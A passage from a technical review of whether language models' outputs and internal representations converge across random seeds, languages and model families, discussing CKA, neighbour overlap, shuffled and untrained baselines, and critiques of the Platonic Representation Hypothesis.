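Suppose the right next token is A, and two models both start by giving a probability of 0.25 to each of A, B, C and D. Later, both give 0.4 to A, but one also gives 0.4 to B and the other gives 0.4 to C, with 0.1 for each remaining token. The loss has fallen from 1.39 to 0.92 in both models, while the KL divergence between them has risen from 0 to 0.42. Two models would have to agree if they predicted the text perfectly, but their predictions can become less alike even as both models get much better.

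After step 2,000, larger models reconverge faster. The smallest level off and finish about as similar to one another as they were with random weights, despite having learned a great deal. The difference between sizes may be larger than it appears, because Fehlauer and colleagues' sample includes a faulty run at 410 million parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues found sudden spikes in the loss for seeds 3 and 4 at that size, and seed 3 is in four of the sample's ten possible pairs.

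How closely the models agree also depends on the word. They converge well on frequent words and on function words such as "the", but on rare words they end up less alike than they were before training.

### Induction heads or the learning rate?

Fehlauer and colleagues link the start of reconvergence to induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help the model repeat what followed it. To estimate when these heads formed, they measured how much better the model predicted the 500th token of a text when given the previous 400 tokens instead of 50. This benefit began to grow around step 2,000, just as the outputs stopped diverging. They suggest that induction heads stabilise training as well as letting models learn from context.

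The learning rate is a competing explanation, because it also peaks at about step 2,000 and then declines. Fehlauer and colleagues acknowledge that this schedule may affect the phases. It can't be the only cause, since the three smallest models had identical learning rates but converged to different degrees. Training copies with a longer warm-up would show whether the turning point moves with the learning rate or still coincides with the appearance of induction heads.

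They found broadly the same phases when models chose between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The MultiBERT models, which fill in missing words using the text on both sides, also diverged and then slowly reconverged. But there are no MultiBERT checkpoints between the random start and step 20,000, so the comparison can't show whether the models converged before they diverged, or whether the turning point coincided with any change in the attention heads.

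### From answers to hidden geometry

The models' answers to multiple-choice questions did not reconverge later in training. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then settled near 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. They suspect the early peak arose because all the models favoured the same wrong answers at first. The lack of reconvergence doesn't contradict the results for probabilities, because two models' probabilities can move closer together without changing which answer either one picks.

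They also trained probes for seven properties, such as parts of speech and sentiment, and the scores followed similar paths for every seed. They conclude that the representations remain similar across seeds. However, probes trained separately on each model can score equally well even when the models' representations are arranged very differently. They compared the directions the probes use only between successive checkpoints of the same run.

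De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, compared hidden geometry directly. They ran 627 sentences through two Pythia models of each size at 29 checkpoints and used RSA to measure how similarly the two models arranged the sentences. Similarity rose throughout training in the models with 160 and 410 million parameters, but peaked and then declined in the smaller ones.

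As in the output study, only the larger models keep growing more alike late in training. The two sets of results differ for steps 256 to 2,000, when the larger models' outputs diverged but their geometry became more similar. These findings can both be true because two models that predict the same word frequencies in every context have matching outputs, even if they represent the contexts differently. Once the models use context, differences already present in their representations begin to affect their outputs.

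The evidence on geometry is limited because it comes from a single pair of models at each size. Some of the similarity could also come from sentence length. The sentences have between 5 and 20 words, and de Varda and colleagues averaged the vectors over tokens, so the averages depend on length in every model. Repeating the analysis with sentences of equal length and all ten seeds would address both problems.

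### Similar layouts in different coordinates

Two models can have the same geometry in different coordinates. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained a sparse autoencoder on one Pythia model with 70 million parameters and used it to reconstruct the activations of eight others with different seeds. From layer 2 onward, the reconstructions were on average worse than guessing the mean activation. After a single Procrustes rotation for each pair and layer, the autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance. The rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones.

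A high recovery score shows mainly that the directions of greatest variance line up. In a much smaller model that McCann also tested, random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations scored 94% to 98%. Comparing the strengths of individual features is a more demanding test, and it shows that the models share details much less than they share a broad layout. After rotation, the average correlation of these strengths between seeds was only 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer.

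McCann also compared the middle of the network at step 3,000 and at the final step of one run. Even after rotation, the autoencoder from the early checkpoint explained only 73% of the variance in the final one. By this measure, two finished models with different seeds are more alike than early and late checkpoints of the same model.

De Varda and colleagues found that the coordinates themselves are not completely arbitrary. For each coordinate in one model, they picked the best-correlated coordinate in the other, then checked the correlation on new sentences. The correlations were higher than after a random rotation, by 0.009 to 0.017 at the end of training. This advantage grew during training but is small enough to be compatible with McCann's results.

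The matching score itself peaked between steps 500 and 2,000 in all but the smallest model, then dropped and partly recovered. The score for rotated models peaked too, so the peak probably doesn't mean the models briefly shared their coordinates. A low effective rank could produce it. If sentences varied along only one line, every coordinate would depend on a sentence's position on that line, and any coordinate would match any other. Li and colleagues found that effective rank collapses at the start of pretraining and then grows, which would raise and then lower the score.

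Agreement also varies with depth. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained up to 50 copies of small GPT-style models and matched each attention head with the most similar head in the same layer of another copy. The heads differed most in the middle layers. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to 0.70 in the fifth. CKA for the residual stream was consistently higher, but the two scores have different scales, so the gap between them is hard to interpret.

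### Models that have each learned one language

Changing the language is a harder test than changing the seed because the models have no training text or vocabulary in common. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues used Goldfish, a family of small models each trained on one language, in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026). They gave models of nine languages translations of the same sentences and calculated CKA for all 36 pairs.

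The average CKA rose at each step from 5 MB of training text to 10, 100 and 1,000 MB. The models had 39 million parameters at the two smaller amounts and 125 million at the two larger ones, so model size can't explain the rise from 5 to 10 MB or from 100 to 1,000 MB. At 1,000 MB, the average in the last layer was 0.76 across four collections of translated sentences.

Models of languages with similar grammar tended to be more alike, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between CKA and a measure of grammatical distance. Pairs of models that predicted their own languages better were also more alike, with a correlation of −0.43 between CKA and loss. Stray English text is unlikely to explain the similarity between models, because an automatic check found that English made up at most 0.1% of the lines in the other languages' training data.

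Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison with five models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters from separate projects. The table shows CKA in the last layer.

| | English | Chinese | Portuguese | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.70 | | | |
| Portuguese | 0.84 | 0.69 | | |
| Polish | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.66 | |
| Italian | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

The average similarity is 0.71, compared with 0.18 when the sentences don't correspond. The similarity therefore doesn't depend on the shared design of the Goldfish models. On the same sentences, the English and Chinese models in the table scored lower than the English and Chinese Goldfish models (0.70 compared with 0.82), even though they have more than ten times as many parameters. A shared design and training recipe may have raised the Goldfish scores.

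The check for stray English covered only the Goldfish data. The Polish model has the architecture of Alibaba's multilingual Qwen 2.5, and if its developers started from Qwen's weights, it is not strictly monolingual. Leaving the Polish model out raises the average to 0.76, so the result doesn't depend on it.

### What the shuffled sentences control for

To see how much CKA arises by chance, Zhou and colleagues used a simpler version of Gröger and colleagues' shuffling test. They shuffled one model's sentences once, so that an English sentence about a flood might be paired with a French one about football. Shuffling changes the pairing but not each model's cloud of points, the length of the vectors or the number of sentences. The difference between the CKA of 0.71 for translations and 0.18 for shuffled sentences must therefore come from something that translations have in common.

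They attribute the difference to meaning, but a sentence and its translation also tend to have similar lengths, punctuation, numbers and names. Shuffling breaks all of these links at once. Shuffling only among sentences of similar length would separate the effect of length from the rest.

Another of their experiments shows that sentence length can't be the main explanation. For each pair of Goldfish models, they fitted a Procrustes rotation on about 4,000 translated sentences and tested it on about 1,000 new ones. After rotation, the nearest vector in the other model belonged to the correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without rotation. Many of the new sentences must have had similar lengths, so length alone could not have identified the right translation so often.

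### Moving a country from English into German

Similar geometry doesn't prove that one model can use another's representations. Zhou and colleagues tested this with questions about capital cities, using the rotations they had already fitted:

1. Run the English model on "The capital of France is" and record the vector for "France" at each layer.
2. Rotate these vectors into the German model's coordinates.
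3. Run the German model on the same kind of sentence about another country, such as Japan, and replace that country's vectors with the rotated ones from a chosen layer onward.
4. Check whether "Paris" becomes more probable.

It did in 85% of cases for German, and in 66% to 85% across five target languages. Vectors from the target model itself succeeded in 76% to 98% of cases. Random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the English ones succeeded about half the time, and unrotated English vectors did worse. The test adds evidence that the later layers of the German model can use what the English vector encodes about France. CKA can't show this, because two models may share structure that neither uses to answer questions.

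Zhou and colleagues describe the German model's prediction as flipping to the English model's answer, but they count a success whenever the new capital's probability rises at all, even if another answer remains much more probable. They also chose the starting layer for each language based on the results. With a fixed starting layer, the success rate for German was 80%.

They tried six other kinds of fact with English and German, such as the continent a country is on. Rotated vectors beat random ones for every kind, with success rates of 47% to 79% for rotated vectors and 5% to 64% for random ones. All these tests used models trained on 1,000 MB of text. Repeating them at 5, 10 and 100 MB would show whether more training makes the models' vectors more interchangeable or only raises their CKA.

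## Whether different model families converge as they improve

Published model families differ in architecture, training text and developer all at once. An influential 2024 hypothesis holds that their internal geometry still becomes more similar as the models improve.

Part of the evidence that models converge as they improve has held up. As language models get stronger, the items they place close together overlap more with those that image models place close together, at least when the captions are informative. Researchers still disagree about whether the overall arrangement of items converges too, because the answer changes with the layer, the preprocessing and the correction for chance. Similarity alone is also a poor measure of how well trained models are, since untrained language models can be more alike than trained ones.

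### The platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. Under the hypothesis, text and images are like those shadows, and better models recover more of the reality behind them.

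The researchers compared a language model with an image model by running 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia through the image model and the pictures' captions through the language model, averaging the caption vectors over tokens. They treated each picture and its caption as the same item. They then calculated neighbour overlap for every pair of layers, one from each model, using each item's ten nearest neighbours, and kept the highest score.

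Language models that predicted text better had higher scores. The best score was 0.16, which means that an average of 1.6 of the ten neighbours matched, while chance would give 0.1 of a neighbour. Huh and colleagues left open whether that counts as strong agreement. The result also depended on the method. They found no strong signal in the last token's vector, and their first attempts with CKA showed only a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind.

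They also compared 78 image models and found that the models that did well on more tasks were more alike. But 49 of them were small networks with the same design, each trained on a different set of real or synthetic images. The weaker models may have differed because they learned from different images.

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. Training on more tasks leaves fewer representations that work for all of them. Larger models are more likely to be able to reach the best solution. Neural networks also tend towards simple solutions, and this tendency may be stronger in larger networks.

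They also analyse an idealised learner that predicts which observations occur together. In the best solution, the similarity between two observations is

$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c$$

where $P(x_a,x_b)$ is the probability of seeing both close together in time and $c$ is a constant. If every event in the world has exactly one picture and one description, these probabilities are the same for pictures and for text, so both learners end up with the same similarities. Real captions break this condition because they leave things out.

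For languages, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, offer a more specific explanation. They generated artificial languages that share abstract grammar rules but differ in surface rules. In this framework, a multilingual model's representations of translations become more similar as the model improves and sees more data.

A language model's overlap with an image model is only indirect evidence about its similarity to other language models. If 1.6 of ten neighbours match, the score does not constrain the other eight or so, so two language models could both raise their scores without becoming more alike.

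### How width and depth inflate similarity

In February 2026, Gröger and colleagues argued that part of the trend came from the size of the models. Take two unrelated models and 101 texts, and suppose that every coordinate has a variance of 1. The covariance between a coordinate in one model and a coordinate in the other averages zero, but its square averages 1/100. CKA's numerator adds up these squares, which can't cancel out. With 10 coordinates in each model there are 100 pairs, and the squares add up to about 1. With 100 coordinates in each there are 10,000 pairs, and they add up to about 100. In general, for vectors of length $d_x$ and $d_y$ and $n$ texts, the expected sum is

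$$\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

The denominator grows too, but not fast enough to compensate. If both models have random $d$-dimensional vectors spread evenly in all directions, CKA on $n$ texts is about $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 texts, that is 0.5 when $d$ is 1,024 and 0.8 when $d$ is 4,096. Real representations use fewer directions, so their chance level is lower but still above zero.

Searching for the best pair of layers adds to the problem, because deeper models have more pairs and the highest chance score tends to rise with the number of pairs. If chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of the 1,024 scores for two 32-layer models would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of the 6,400 for two 80-layer models would be about 3.7. The real difference is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other.

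The shuffling test that Gröger and colleagues use corrects for both effects. They take the highest real score, $T$, and set a threshold $\tau$ at the 95th percentile of the highest scores from shuffled captions. The calibrated score is $(T-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, or zero if $T$ is below $\tau$.

Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, and a large one scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40. The calibrated scores are 0.20 and 0.17, so the apparent rise with size becomes a slight fall.

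Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of language and image models. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For neighbour overlap, whose chance level doesn't depend on width, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on overall geometry, and call this the Aristotelian hypothesis.

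Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest that width may also have a real effect. They treat a representation as a sum of a few attribute directions plus noise. Wider models can keep these directions closer to perpendicular, so attributes interfere less and similarities between representations reflect shared attributes more accurately. A correction based on shuffling wouldn't remove this agreement, because the agreement depends on matching each picture with its own caption.

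### Coarse and fine neighbours

Neighbour overlap can overstate how similar two models are when the set of items is small. Among 1,024 pictures, a photo of a car may have only one other car near it, so both models pick that one. Among a million, an image model may pick a car in the same pose while a language model picks a caption about the same make. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the set of pictures from 1,024 to 15 million and still compared ten neighbours. The overlap between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models of the same kind still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the enlarged sets.

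The overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbours was always 1% of the set's size. The trend with ability also depended on the number of neighbours. With a million pictures, it vanished for ten neighbours and returned for 10,000. The original evidence therefore seems to concern broad categories more than fine distinctions.

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the trend continued in newer language models that beat Llama 3 70B on at least one benchmark. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the line fitted to the original models predicted each new model's overlap less accurately than the new models' average did. Leaving out instruction-tuned and reasoning models didn't improve the fit, so post-training probably isn't the reason it was poor. On two measures closer to next-token prediction, the trend partly continued.

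Six language models from several families arranged the captions for pictures in the same category almost identically, with RSA correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, which leaves little room for further convergence. However, all six models were given the same long captions, and the shared wording could account for part of the agreement.

### Relations, distances and the calibration itself

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) points out that the Aristotelian argument mixes two distinctions. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores exact distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have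 in common.

After calibration, tree overlap rose with model size much as neighbour overlap did, and across the 204 pairs the two had a rank correlation of 0.968. You and colleagues then gave each shared link a weight that depends on how well its length matches:

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_A - \log d_B|}{t}\right)$$

Here $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the link's rescaled lengths in the two models, and a smaller $t$ makes the matching stricter. For lengths that differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at $t=1$, 0.39 at $t=0.1$ and almost zero at $t=0.01$. At these settings, neighbour overlap kept 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value, and tree overlap kept nearly the same shares. Both overlaps also rose less with model size as the matching became stricter. The paper concludes that models converge on relations at both scales but much less on distances. The 86% kept at $t=1$ suggests that the distances are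 still roughly similar, typically differing by perhaps 15% to 20%.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) questioned both conclusions a month later. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88% of those shared between trees in the paper's comparisons, so tree overlap mostly measures the same thing as neighbour overlap with a single neighbour. The remaining links matched more often than chance, but the paper did not establish a trend with model size, so the evidence that global relations converge is weak.

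Their objection to the calibration begins with a formula for the average CKA after shuffling:

$$\frac{\sqrt{D_A D_B}}{n-1}$$

where $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the participation ratios of the two sets of representations. The chance level thus depends on effective dimension and differs between layers. Suppose that with 1,024 texts, the best real score is 0.40, from two layers that each have an effective dimension of 50. Their chance level is 0.05. If another pair of layers has an effective dimension of 300, its chance level is 0.29, and that pair will determine the threshold even though it didn't supply the best score. The calibrated result is then about 0.15, compared with 0.37 if the threshold came from the best pair itself.

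If the largest chance level grows with model size, calibration can erase or reverse a trend. Shi and colleagues measured rank correlations between model size and CKA in four families:

| Family | Parameters | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA 1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
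| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families when the layer was fixed, either in the middle or at the end. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. Their explanation is incomplete, because calibrating each pair of layers before choosing the best one also reversed the trend in LLaMA 1, contrary to their prediction. LLaMA 1 and OpenLLaMA also had only three model sizes each, too few for a significant trend.

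Preprocessing mattered just as much. Huh and colleagues had clipped the largest activations. With clipping, the middle layers of BLOOMZ showed a rising trend in both CKA (0.70) and neighbour overlap (0.84). Without it, both trended downward (−1.00 and −0.92). A few very large coordinates can therefore reverse the trend even in the measure that survived calibration.

The chance level of raw CKA depends on effective dimension, which rises and falls during pretraining. The chance level can therefore change between checkpoints, and two models could seem to converge or diverge for that reason alone.

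### Newer models and better captions

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues tested 21 language models on several sets of captions in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (November 2026). They measured how much each model's neighbours overlapped with an image model's, then correlated that overlap with the model's score on MMLU, the exam benchmark. The correlation was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.26 with another set of short captions, but 0.66 with detailed descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 when they shortened those descriptions to a tenth of their length, so the quality of the captions seems to matter more than their length.

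This doesn't necessarily contradict the plateau that Koepke and colleagues found. The 21 models include old ones such as BLOOMZ, and a correlation across old and new models can be positive even if the newest have stopped improving. Repeating the analysis on the new models alone, with the detailed captions, would show whether the two results conflict.

Herbst and colleagues found that language models' overlap with image models had a correlation of 0.73 with scores on a science test, but no significant correlation with mathematical problem-solving. Overlap may therefore reflect knowledge of the visible world more than general ability. Small models trained in other ways can also align more closely with image models than large language models do. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) describes a text model with 109 million parameters that learned by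 predicting representations instead of tokens. Its alignment was 0.184, compared with 0.154 for Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters.

Captions also affect CKA. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, used several captions for each scene to separate what they share from what is specific to one caption. Let $B$ be the covariance of the shared part of the representations and $W$ that of the specific part. If every caption goes with the same picture, then

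$$\text{CKA}_{\text{observed}} = \text{CKA}_{\text{shared}} \times \frac{\lVert B\rVert_F}{\lVert B+W\rVert_F}$$

The observed score is half the shared score if $W$ equals $B$, and a third of it if $W$ is twice $B$. A model that is more sensitive to wording therefore scores lower even if it captures the scene equally well. Kutlu found that observed CKA fell with size in the Pythia family, largely because the larger models' vectors varied more between captions of the same scene. Shi and colleagues found that CKA rose with size in the same family. The two studies used different captions and estimated CKA differently, so the direction of the trend isn't determined by the models alone.

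### Untrained models and failed problems

All these corrections test whether two models are more alike than they would be by chance. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) also compared untrained models. They ran 800 problems in maths, science, common sense and common misconceptions through 14 instruction-tuned language models, then through versions with random weights.

| Comparison | CKA | Neighbour overlap |
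|---|---|---|
| Untrained models | 0.864 | 0.592 |
| Trained models | 0.612 | 0.435 |
| Problems that 0 to 4 of the 14 models solved | 0.897 | 0.645 |
| Problems that 10 to 14 of the 14 models solved | 0.830 | 0.584 |

The untrained models were more alike on both measures. A network with random weights still tends to give similar vectors to texts with similar words and formats. Two such networks can therefore both place a maths problem closer to other maths problems than to a question about misconceptions. A shuffled baseline tests whether two models share any structure, but it would not rule out this similarity, which comes from the texts rather than from chance. Comparing trained models with untrained ones helps to show whether the shared structure was learned.

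Usama and Chang infer that models start out similar and diverge during training. They compare only the start and end of training, and the models may not diverge steadily in between. The larger Pythia models trained with different seeds grew more alike throughout training in how they arrange sentences internally.

In science and misconceptions, the models were also clearly more alike on problems that most of them failed. The gap was negligible for common sense and reversed for maths, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that maths problems have few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways. On hard problems, attention was spread more evenly over the text, which may leave the vectors closer to an average of the input. That would make the models alike for much the same reason that untrained models are.

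The pattern also appeared in four base models, where CKA fell from 0.962 on problems that none of them solved to 0.827 on problems that all four solved. Usama and Chang give the gap as 0.117, although these figures differ by 0.135. Either gap is larger than the 0.067 for the tuned models, and Usama and Chang suggest that tuning may weaken the effect. But the base test compares unanimous failure with unanimous success, while the tuned models' test uses much broader groups, which would tend to shrink the tuned models' gap. The same four-model test could be run on tuned models, because the 14 include ones from the same four families at the same sizes.

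The absolute scores warrant caution because Usama and Chang didn't subtract a shuffled baseline. With an effective dimension of 50, chance CKA would be 0.06 for 800 problems but 0.25 for 200, roughly the size of each of the hard and easy groups. This may partly explain why both groups score well above the 0.612 for all problems combined.

Untrained models are the most similar to each other, and trained models are more similar on science questions they get wrong than on those they get right, so similarity does not measure maturity. A high similarity score is informative only if it exceeds what the input alone produces. Jeong reports an average correlation of 0.83 between the emotion geometries of five model families, but without this baseline. Running his passages through the same architectures with random weights would show how much of the agreement comes from training.

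### Finished models and training histories

Most of these studies can't show how a language model changes during training. Huh, Gröger, You, Herbst, Kutlu and their colleagues compared finished models that differ in size, ability or family. Shi and colleagues did the same in their tests of language models, though they also varied the training of some small networks. Bangachev and colleagues found more agreement between models trained on more data, but such models usually differ in other ways too.

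Post-training gets even less attention. The BLOOMZ models are instruction-tuned, while LLaMA 1 and OpenLLaMA are base models, so comparisons across these families mix differences in ability with differences in post-training. Koepke and colleagues checked their trend again using only base models, and Usama and Chang tested four base models separately. Neither study compared a base model directly with its own tuned version.

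*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) follows models through training, but these models predict how a physical scene will change. Between about 10 and 50 passes through the training data, their neighbour overlap with a reference model rose slightly, fell or levelled off, depending on the model and the environment.

Researchers could test directly whether language model families converge by comparing checkpoints of OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Apertus and Pythia from several points in training. They would use the same texts and fixed layers, and subtract both a shuffled and an untrained baseline. Adding the SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints of the OLMo models would show whether post-training moves a model closer to other families or further from them.
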